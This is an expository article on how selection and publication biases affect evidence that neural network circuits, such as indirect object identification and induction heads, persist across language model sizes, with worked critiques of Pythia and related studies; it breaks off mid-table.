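# Selection and publication biases in the evidence that neural network mechanisms persist across model sizes

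## What it means for a mechanism to persist across model sizes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence, and look for its mechanism, the internal computation that produces it. They do most of this work in small language models, where experiments need less compute. A mechanism found in one model persists across model sizes if it is also present in a larger or smaller one. Many papers report persistence, but it is less clear how often mechanisms persist in general, because researchers chose which mechanisms and models to study, what would count as finding a mechanism again, and which results to write up.

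### Transformers and circuits

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which its layers read from and add to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it carries everything one layer passes to a later one and does no processing itself.

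Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head at one position gives weight to (or "attends" to) certain earlier positions and copies information from them into the stream at its own position. MLP blocks consist of neurons and process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

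The field's standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, correctly completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 such sentences. It gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

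A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, striking out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three classes perform the main steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

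A mechanism is a computation, and a circuit is the small set of components and connections that carries it out in a particular model. A larger model could run the same steps with different heads in different layers, in which case the mechanism would persist even though the circuit had changed.

### How researchers find a circuit and check it

The simplest experiment is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component's output to see what the model loses. A crude version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the output's usual average. They instead replaced a head's output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar.

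Activation patching uses two runs of the model. For the John and Mary sentence, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) pairs the normal prompt with a corrupted one in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter copies one component's activity from the corrupted run into the normal run and measures how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls. A large fall means the component matters to the task.

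Patching everything separately is expensive. GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections between components, and the number grows with the model. Researchers therefore often use attribution scores, which estimate what patching would do. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the basic version for a connection as

score = (z′ − z) · (slope of the loss)

where z is the activity the connection carries on the normal prompt, z′ is its activity on the corrupted prompt, and the loss measures how badly the model does the task. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model score every connection at once. The estimate can go wrong where the slope happens to be flat at the normal prompt even though a larger change would do damage. Hanna and colleagues' improved method averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, and many of the recent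 studies use it.

Once there is a candidate circuit, the usual check is faithfulness: how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces when the experimenter disables everything outside it. In the normalised form that Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, take from an earlier benchmark,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

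Here m is the score on the task, C is the circuit running alone, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted one. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio that leaves out the corrupted baseline, and by that measure their 26 heads reached 87% of GPT-2 small's logit gap. There is no agreed threshold. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85%, and Tigges and colleagues aimed for 80%.

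A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated. So if an ablation does no harm in a new model, the known mechanism may be absent, or other components may be compensating for its loss.

### Induction heads and the Pythia models

Induction heads continue a sequence that has started to repeat. If the text contains token A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. In the later layer, the induction head uses these records to find the position just after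 the previous occurrence of the current token, and copies the token at that position.

In very small models, researchers can identify the mechanism from the weights. This is much harder in larger models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens. Using random tokens rules out that a head is just predicting a plausible next word. This definition made it practical to look for induction heads in models of many sizes, but it also means that the claim that a large model has induction heads is much more about what certain heads do than how they do it.

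Comparing sizes fairly requires models that differ in little else. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the open models in *Pythia* for this kind of work, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained all eight on about 300 billion tokens of the same public text, in the same order, and saved 154 snapshots of each model during training.

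Even in Pythia, models of different sizes also differ in their number of layers and in the number of attention heads per layer. The 160M model has 12 layers of 12 heads, the 410M model has 24 layers of 16, and the 1B model has 16 layers of 8. The 1B model therefore has fewer heads than the 160M model (128 against 144), and "the same head in the larger model" has no obvious meaning. Two models of the same size may also differ internally even if only their seed, the random starting point of training, is different. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the suite, making ten seeds at each of five sizes, so researchers can see how much models of one size vary before attributing a difference to scale.

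### The universality hypothesis

The idea that different networks arrive at the same internals predates the work on language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers and made three deliberately speculative claims. The third, universality, reads: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curved edge. They had seen curve detectors in several architectures, but called their evidence anecdotal and left open whether such low-level features were "the exception or the rule".

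If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and others do not. In those cases, researchers need to know how often lessons carry over, not just whether they do.

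Persistence across sizes is a narrower claim than universality, but much of the field's strategy depends on it. Elhage and colleagues began with attention-only transformers of at most two layers, hoping that the patterns they found would apply to larger models. Shao and colleagues note that most direct circuit discovery still uses models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, and that finding circuits gets harder and takes more computation as models grow. They instead learn a mapping that predicts a large model's circuit from a small one's. The mapping worked best from the 1B to the 3B version of Llama 3 and less well across larger size gaps. Since it learns from the large model's own responses, its success is only indirect evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

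*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits differed between architectures at around 1 billion parameters, and noted that if the same held at the frontier, every leading model would need its own analysis. This comparison was between architectures rather than sizes, but the consequence would be much the same if mechanisms did not persist across sizes.

### The persistence rate

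A transfer test checks whether a mechanism found in one model, the source, is present in another, the target. A null transfer is a test that does not find it. The persistence rate is the share of a defined set of mechanisms in the source that are also present in a target of another size:

persistence rate = (mechanisms in the set that pass the test in the target) / (all mechanisms in the set)

The formula is simple, but it can't be calculated until someone specifies the set of mechanisms, the pair of models and the test for whether two mechanisms are the same. Changing any of these can change the result, even when the networks themselves haven't changed.

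The share of mechanisms that persist across model sizes depends on how one counts them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) prompt by prompt and found that, within a single model, they fall into distinct clusters by sentence format. IOI could therefore count as one mechanism or several. If eight of ten listed mechanisms persist, including IOI, the rate is 80%. Splitting IOI into two entries by format, only one of which persists, would lower the rate to 8 in 11, or 73%.

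The size of the parts also matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured what share of a single prompt's circuit consists of parts that recur in at least half of the prompts for the same task. The median was 88.6% when the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. So at the level of neurons, there is often no stable list of parts to look for in a second model.

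Even within one model family, whether a mechanism persists can depend on which sizes are compared. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, switched off all the attention heads in the first layer of three Qwen2.5 models and measured the damage to factual recall (completing "The capital of France is", for instance). Accuracy fell by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model, but by only 36% in the 0.5B model. If the mechanism is "recall depends almost wholly on the first attention layer", it persists from 1.5B to 7B but not from 0.5B to 1.5B. Removing the entire first layer of attention may also do general damage that has little to do with facts. Some pairs can't be compared at all. Pythia-70M never learns the IOI task, so it has no IOI mechanism to compare with another model's. Whoever computes the persistence rate has to say whether such a case counts as a failure or is excluded.

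Whether a mechanism counts as persisting also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from their original model. They again found a small number of heads that wrote directly to the output, but not all of them attended to the two names as the name movers in GPT-2 small do. This result could be counted as persistence or as a failure to transfer. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the IOI algorithm tends to recur across the Pythia sizes they examined, but they also observed that Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. This difference doesn't count against persistence if the test is whether the small model's classes of head reappear in the large one, but it does if the two circuits must have the same classes.

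Published findings seem to conflict on whether Pythia-160M has an induction mechanism. Tigges and colleagues' account of that model's IOI circuit includes induction heads. Venkatesh tested the same model on repeated random tokens and reported no measurable induction circuit, although the model scored so far below chance that the prompts may partly explain the result. Induction can persist from Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B only if the smaller model has it, so the question of persistence makes sense under the first finding but not the second. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which two circuits might correspond, so "the same mechanism" is ambiguous until a study specifies which it means.

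### Where bias can enter

Selection bias is distortion that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about. Publication bias arises when a result's chance of appearing in print depends on what it shows. A persistence rate drawn from published work is open to both, and also to bias in the measurement itself. The points of entry, in the order in which a study reaches them, are:

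1. **Choice of mechanism.** Researchers may test the mechanisms that were easiest to find in the first model, and these may also be the likeliest to recur.

2. **Choice of task.** A comparison across sizes needs a task that the smallest model can do, which leaves out whatever only large models can do.

3. **Choice of models.** Two neighbouring sizes from one family may give a mechanism a better chance of reappearing than two models far apart in size or training.

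4. **Criterion of sameness.** A loose test passes more mechanisms than a strict one, and a researcher who settles on the test after seeing the results can tilt the answer without meaning to.

5. **Decision to report.** An author who takes a null transfer for a botched experiment may never write it up.

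## Checking how the mechanisms were chosen

A claim that mechanisms persist across model sizes is only as general as the set of mechanisms that researchers tested. Papers seldom describe this set outright, but a reader can usually reconstruct it from the methods section by listing everything the researchers might have tested and noting what each design step removed and why. Removing mechanisms for reasons unrelated to whether they recur reduces the amount of evidence without biasing it, but if a step removed the mechanisms least likely to recur, the measured persistence rate will be too high.

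The study of the Pythia models by Tigges and colleagues is a good case to practise on because it tests persistence across sizes directly, explains most of its choices, and is cited by other researchers for a broad conclusion. Shao and colleagues, for example, list it among works suggesting that larger models often don't solve tasks with entirely different algorithms from smaller ones.

### A worked case: circuits in the Pythia models

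Most circuit research looks at one model at the end of training. Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether its results also hold earlier in training and at other sizes. They used four tasks, with 70 or 200 prompts each:

- IOI, the John and Mary task
- greater-than: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- gendered pronouns: continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he"
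- subject-verb agreement: continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"

They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion. They scored every connection with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the slope-averaging method of Hanna and colleagues. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and repeated this at checkpoints throughout training.

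Abilities and the heads that support them appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model began to solve IOI. All the models except Pythia-70M ended up about equally good at each task.

For IOI, the researchers also checked whether the models run the same algorithm. They worked out Pythia-160M's circuit at the end of training, following the original analysis of GPT-2 small, and divided it into three steps: induction and duplicate-token heads first, then S-inhibition heads, and last the name movers together with copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared. For each step they calculated

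step score = (effect of the heads of known types) / (effect of all heads that feed the same step)

They measured these effects by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to chosen later components. A score of 100% would mean that heads of the known types account for all of the heads' contribution at that step. In models from 160M to 2.8B, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The scores stayed level through training even though individual heads gained and lost their roles. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task.

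Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns.

### What the design left out

Each choice in the design narrowed the evidence behind the claim that algorithms persist.

| Choice | Kept | Left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
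| Model family | Pythia | All others | Checkpoints at many sizes |
| Tasks | Four tasks | Tasks that small models can't do, or that no one had explained | Feasible for small models; earlier papers give clues to the mechanism |
| Models searched for circuits | 70M to 2.8B | 6.9B and 12B | Computing cost |
| Task for the algorithm check | IOI | The other three | IOI has the most thorough earlier analysis |
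| Models in the algorithm check | 160M to 2.8B | 70M as well | It does not learn IOI |
| Components with a role | Attention heads | MLP blocks and neurons | Researchers understand their general behaviour poorly |
| Heads counted | Those that pass a test for a known type | Unclassified heads | Tests exist only for known types |

The remaining evidence shows that one algorithm persists in one model family, over a 17-fold range of sizes. This is a useful case study, but a sample of one mechanism is too small to tell whether 90% or 30% of mechanisms persist in general.

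The choice of tasks probably biases the result upwards, since the mechanisms that researchers have managed to explain may also be the most likely to recur. This argument is plausible but isn't based on a measurement. A less obvious filter is that the comparison across sizes started with a mechanism that had already transferred once. IOI was originally explained in GPT-2 small, a model from another family, so the mechanism had to recur in Pythia-160M before anyone could follow it up through the Pythia sizes.

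Tigges and colleagues left out the 6.9B and 12B models because of cost, not because of anything they found there. But these models are the closest to those that small-model research is supposed to inform, and there is a hint that they differ from smaller ones: they learned IOI more slowly than the models from 410M to 2.8B, with learning curves more like Pythia-160M's. Slower learning needn't mean a different mechanism. Venkatesh later tested IOI in Pythia-6.9B and found that disabling three heads did 80% of the possible damage, compared with five heads in the 160M model and two in the 1.4B. So a few heads still matter a great deal at that size, but Venkatesh did not test whether they are name movers, S-inhibition heads or something else.

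The step score's numerator counts only known types of head, but its denominator also includes unclassified heads, so the score falls if they account for more of the effect. This avoids a serious flaw but leaves two gaps. First, a score of 70% leaves 30% of the heads' effect to heads of no known type, and the paper doesn't explain what these do. They might be many weak heads with nothing in common, or they might belong to a second mechanism. Second, the score compares heads only with other heads, so it could stay just as high if a larger model did part of the task in its MLP blocks instead.

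The growth in circuit size is ambiguous for a similar reason. Tigges and colleagues take it to mean that more heads share the same roles in larger models. The step scores for IOI give this interpretation some support, but the other three tasks have no such scores, and their extra components could just as well be doing something new.

Besides the missing duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M, the search found that copy-suppression heads play a different role there than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, they hurt performance by lowering the score of the right name, whereas in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which helps. A test that only identified the type of head would have missed this difference because it wouldn't measure whether the heads help or hurt.

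Tigges and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their tasks are narrow, that harder tasks allow more possible algorithms and may well show different trends, and that they can't tell whether the results are specific to Pythia. They conclude in their discussion that small models can "sometimes" provide insights into larger ones. The title, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, has no such qualification, and later citations tend to leave it out too.

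### Forward persistence and backward coverage

To search for a known mechanism, a researcher scores every head in the larger model against a description of it, such as "heads that attend to a name and copy it to the output". High scores are good evidence that the mechanism is there, but low scores are much harder to interpret, because a low-scoring head may do nothing useful or may belong to a mechanism that nobody has described yet. The search can therefore give the same positive result whether the known mechanism produces nearly all of the behavior being studied or a new one produces most of it.

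It helps to separate two rates:

forward persistence = (mechanisms in both models) / (all mechanisms in the small model)

backward coverage = (mechanisms in both models) / (all mechanisms in the large model)

Forward persistence is the persistence rate with the small model as the source. Suppose a small model has 20 mechanisms, a large one has 100, and 16 of the small model's recur in the large one. Forward persistence is then 16/20, or 80%, and backward coverage is 16/100, or 16%. Backward coverage would be only 20% even if all 20 had recurred. Mechanisms can therefore usually persist even when most of the large model's mechanisms are new.

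Researchers who have explained a mechanism in a small model need forward persistence to judge whether the explanation still applies to a larger one. But much of the appeal of small-model research comes from the hope of understanding the large model by studying the small one, and that depends on backward coverage. A search that starts from the small model's mechanisms can only measure forward persistence, so researchers would have to start from the large model to measure backward coverage.

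Simple counts may make backward coverage look worse than it is. Tigges and colleagues suggest their results fit a theory in which models learn tasks in order of how often they appear in the training text. If so, the 84 extra mechanisms in the example would mostly be for rarer tasks, and the 16 shared ones might account for a large part of the model's everyday behaviour. That is less reassuring for anyone studying the large model for an ability the small one lacks.

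The IOI results give a small real example. Name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads appear in every Pythia size checked, while duplicate-token heads appear only in the models above 160M. If each type counts as one entry, forward persistence from Pythia-160M is 3 out of 3 and backward coverage is 3 out of 4. But the list of types came from earlier work, so it would omit any new type of head that exists only in the larger models. Counting such a type would lower backward coverage further.

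### How the evidence on induction heads changes with size

Induction heads show that a known mechanism can persist while another one takes over much of the work. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant that a model gets better at predicting text as it reads more of it, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 models and rated the strength of their own evidence:

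| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation. In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale series, which runs from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For those models, they could show only that induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves sharply.

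Olsson and colleagues warned that something else could cause both changes. For example, the model might at that point learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction possible along with much else. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the timing was less precise. They extended the claim to large models by analogy, arguing that the mechanism is probably the same because all their measurements look much the same from the smallest models to the largest. They thought the strongest alternative was that larger models have room for other kinds of cross-layer heads, which above some size could together contribute more than induction heads.

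The 2022 work gave good evidence that induction heads exist at every size tested, but much weaker evidence that they remain the main mechanism. Researchers have since run ablations in larger models. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) summarises one by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads cut the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

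*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on structured sequences of synthetic tokens. With their induction heads removed, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This is causal evidence that all three models use induction heads for the task. The 3-billion-parameter model's remaining accuracy might come from another mechanism, or from induction heads too weak to meet the researchers' cutoff.

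The most direct test of the alternative is in Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. They removed each type of head in turn from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using prompts with ten worked examples and one new question. Because some heads behave partly like both types, they kept the top function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

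In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples. In larger models, the function-vector heads mattered more and more. Above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random, even though induction heads scored similarly on the standard repeated-token test at every model size. A researcher who identified induction heads as important for learning from examples in the 70M model, and then looked for them in the 7B model, would have correctly reported that the mechanism persists. But the researcher would have missed the heads that matter most for learning from examples in the larger model.

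This result depends on the definition of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on the loss measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrows as models grow. The result also depends on the treatment of heads that act as both types. When the researchers did not exclude the top function-vector heads from removal, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads.

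*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) later found a similar split when it compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. In the two non-standard models, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text. So a model's reliance on induction heads varies with how researchers build it, as well as with its size.

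A high induction score is also a poor guide to how much a head matters. Sabry and Belz trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text only and some on text with short copied sequences mixed in. The copied sequences reliably raised induction scores but did not consistently improve learning from examples. When they removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, the models trained on ordinary text had the largest relative drop, which indicates that these models depended more on their induction heads even though those heads had lower scores.

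Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their findings challenge strong versions of universality. They also show that a persistence rate depends on how each mechanism is described. "Some heads continue repeated sequences" is true at every size, but "Induction heads are a main mechanism for learning from examples" is true at 70 million parameters and false at 7 billion. The comparison covers two known types of head, so it could have missed a third mechanism.

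### Other ways of choosing tasks

Venkatesh also studied familiar cases, namely IOI, induction and factual recall, and lists as a limitation that they were chosen for their "prior literature support". The study compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, whose attention heads share some weights within groups. The Qwen circuits were far more concentrated. On IOI, disabling one head was enough to do 80% of the possible damage in each Qwen model, while the Pythia models required disabling two to five.

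Venkatesh attributes this to the shared weights, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that the effects of these can't be fully separated from those of architecture. The factual recall results are also inconsistent. A single paragraph gives the number of ablations Qwen2.5-0.5B needs as one and then as eight, while the table gives one. The number matters because Venkatesh reports an abrupt change between the 0.5B and 1.5B models. If one is correct, all three Qwen models are equally concentrated by this measure, and only the location of the key head differs. The text and the table also disagree on whether the large drops in accuracy came from disabling a single group of heads in the first layer or all of them. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the Qwen recall results are weak evidence either for or against persistence.

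The Pythia half of the same experiment shows how much the choice of test items can matter. Venkatesh tested each model twice, on all the facts it knew and on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew. These are the numbers of heads it took to do 80% of the damage:

| Model | Facts it knew | Heads, on its own facts | Heads, on the 84 shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 135 |
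| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 93 |

Recall of the shared facts depends on dozens of heads at every size, but on each model's own facts the number falls from 135 to four across sizes. Using only items that the smallest model can handle hid most of this change, and persistence studies routinely restrict their tasks in the same way. This is a single comparison from a paper with other inconsistencies, so it needs repeating, but few other results show this kind of selection effect so directly.

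Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods of locating mechanisms. They chose two tasks because many papers had studied them (IOI and arithmetic) and two because few or none had (simple multiple-choice questions and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset). They were concerned that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may make progress only on those.

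Their figures also show how a small-model filter would have shortened the list of tasks. GPT-2 small gets 92% on IOI, but 6% on the multiple-choice questions, 0% on addition, 10% on subtraction and 3% on ARC. If a study included only tasks that every model could do, and GPT-2 small were the smallest model, only IOI would remain. If Qwen2.5-0.5B were the smallest, the multiple-choice questions (100%) and the easier ARC questions (73%) would stay in.

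The benchmark doesn't measure persistence, so we can't use it to learn whether mechanisms for the little-studied tasks recur less often. Choosing tasks for their novelty also doesn't produce a fair sample. But a persistence study that mixed familiar and unfamiliar tasks in this way could at least compare how often mechanisms recur in the two groups.

### When a search for a known mechanism is the right test

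One of the advantages of searching for known mechanisms is that it takes less work and compute than an open-ended search. To score heads for induction, a researcher needs only some repeated random tokens and the model's attention weights, and doesn't have to explain the large model from scratch. Even with efficient methods, Tigges and colleagues had to leave out the two largest Pythia models. An open-ended search of those models would have taken far more compute.

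These searches are also real tests, because they sometimes come back negative and so don't just confirm what the researchers expected. Tigges and colleagues could have found no name movers in the larger models, and they did find a circuit without duplicate-token heads. Wang and colleagues got mixed results in GPT-2 medium. A positive result is stronger evidence when the mechanism could easily have failed the test, which depends on how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same.

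For some purposes, only one named mechanism matters. Suppose an engineer has a tool that changes how a small model handles names by editing its S-inhibition heads, and wants to use it on a larger model. The engineer needs to know whether the larger model has such heads and whether they do the same job. It matters little what the other mechanisms are, or how many are new, unless they can do that job instead.

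People go wrong when they add up results of this kind and treat the total as a rate for mechanisms in general. One way to avoid this is to state each finding in full. For the study of the Pythia models, the full finding is that in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, head types already known from other models generally account for more than half of what attention heads contribute to each step of IOI.

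## Checking whether only simple mechanisms were tested

To test whether a mechanism persists, researchers have to find it in one model and be able to look for it in another. This requirement may restrict the evidence to simple mechanisms and so inflate the persistence rate. The argument has three steps:

1. A transfer test needs a behaviour that both models show, so tasks beyond the smaller model never enter the sample.
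2. The remaining tasks are simple, and simple tasks have few possible solutions.
3. When a task has few solutions, two models are more likely to arrive at the same one, so the mechanisms that researchers can test are the ones most likely to recur.

This is the truncation argument. A truncated sample omits every case beyond some limit, here what the small model can do. Researchers clearly do leave out tasks that small models fail, but there is much less evidence that simple tasks have fewer solutions or that complex mechanisms recur less often.

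### Tasks that small models cannot do

Excluding tasks that a model does poorly is standard practice. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, hold that studying a circuit only makes sense if the model does the task reliably, and they tested each model only on tasks it did reasonably well. Llama-3.1-8B qualified for all four tasks, while GPT-2 small qualified for IOI and continuing a repeated sequence but not for addition or entity binding (reading which object is in which box and then saying what is in box D).

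Comparing mechanisms across model sizes can exclude tasks that only large models can do. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a large model, examined how Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. When the models had to give the letter of the right answer, the 70B version scored 68%, but the 1B and 7B versions scored 25% and 26%, no better than guessing, so they had no working mechanism to compare with the large model's. The 7B version did somewhat better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter.

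In the 70B model, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter's score. The heads attended to the letters themselves. The researchers had thought the model might instead use something like induction, attaching each letter to the text of its answer, then attending to the right text and reading off the letter. They explained the heads as picking out the nth item in a list. This explanation worked well for the labels A to D, but with random letters as labels it accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

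The study by Lieberum and colleagues is good evidence that the methods work on a large model, but it isn't evidence for or against persistence, because only one of their models could do the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* nevertheless cites the study as finding that different models use different heads for the same task.

Small models can fail simple tasks. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared late because such questions are rare in training text, not because they are hard for a network to learn. Results from later models support this. Qwen2.5-0.5B got all of MIB's simple multiple-choice questions right, though it is less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's size. So the filter removes any task that a particular small model happened not to learn, including some simple ones.

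Which mechanisms get tested also depends on how researchers measure a model's ability. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* treats GPT-2 small as unable to do indirect object identification (IOI), because it preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues had found that it almost always did. The two papers use similar sentences, so the gap probably comes from some difference in set-up. If applied strictly, the later paper's test would exclude the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which is the field's best-known circuit.

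Parts of a mechanism can also be present in a model that fails the task. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave five Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Only the 14B model got most of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest models (0.6B and 1.7B) always output "a".

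The researchers then examined the models with transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express what an MLP block does as features that are easier to interpret. They also found features for the planned word in the 4B and 8B models. When they boosted these features fivefold on prompts the models had got wrong, the models output "an" much more often. A study that required success at both sizes would have missed these half-formed mechanisms.

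Even among the tasks that small models can do, researchers tend to pick the easy ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this "streetlight interpretability" and warns that it makes circuit discovery look easier than it is. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly criticizes the use of simplified tasks and small models. There are often good reasons for the choice. Tigges and colleagues needed tasks that small models could do, and Trott studied 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand, and chose three tasks that looked simple. But these choices, like the limits of small models, narrow the sample toward simpler tasks and mechanisms.

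### Whether simple tasks have fewer solutions

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make a serious argument in *Contravariance Theory* that, for networks of a fixed size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, because an easy task leaves much of the network free to vary while a hard one requires nearly all of it. This contradicts the assumption, which may seem natural, that a simple task leaves less room for variety.

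Their first theorem concerns two networks whose activity matches up to a linear transformation in two adjacent layers. It gives a minimum for how many individual units in the earlier layer must also match one to one:

share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the minimum number that a network of that design needs there to solve the task. If a task needs 900 of 1,000 units, at least 90% must match. If it needs only 10, the theorem guarantees only a 1% match, though more may match in practice.

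The theorem covers layered networks with two common activation functions, but not attention heads, and it assumes the networks already match closely. Even so, it makes the direction of the bias uncertain. A large language model doing IOI has much spare capacity, so on this reasoning its solution could easily differ from a small model's. If so, the simple tasks in the published record would make persistence look rarer than it is.

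Experiments on tiny networks confirm that a simple task can have many solutions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on). They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit. These are competing explanations of one network, so they mainly show that the standard tests do little to narrow down the explanation.

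*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares separately trained networks. All 30 of its recurrent networks solved their task perfectly, but the smallest set of units that carried the relevant information contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Among the language models, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while models trained from other seeds needed two. Different circuits can carry out the same mechanism, so these results are weaker evidence about mechanisms than about circuits.

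Rai and colleagues give a rough comparison between tasks. They wrote several variants of each task, for example with two or three people, or in the active or passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it also worked on the others, within the same model:

| Task | Pairs of variants | Pairs where each circuit worked on both |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 |
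| Addition | 5 | 3 |
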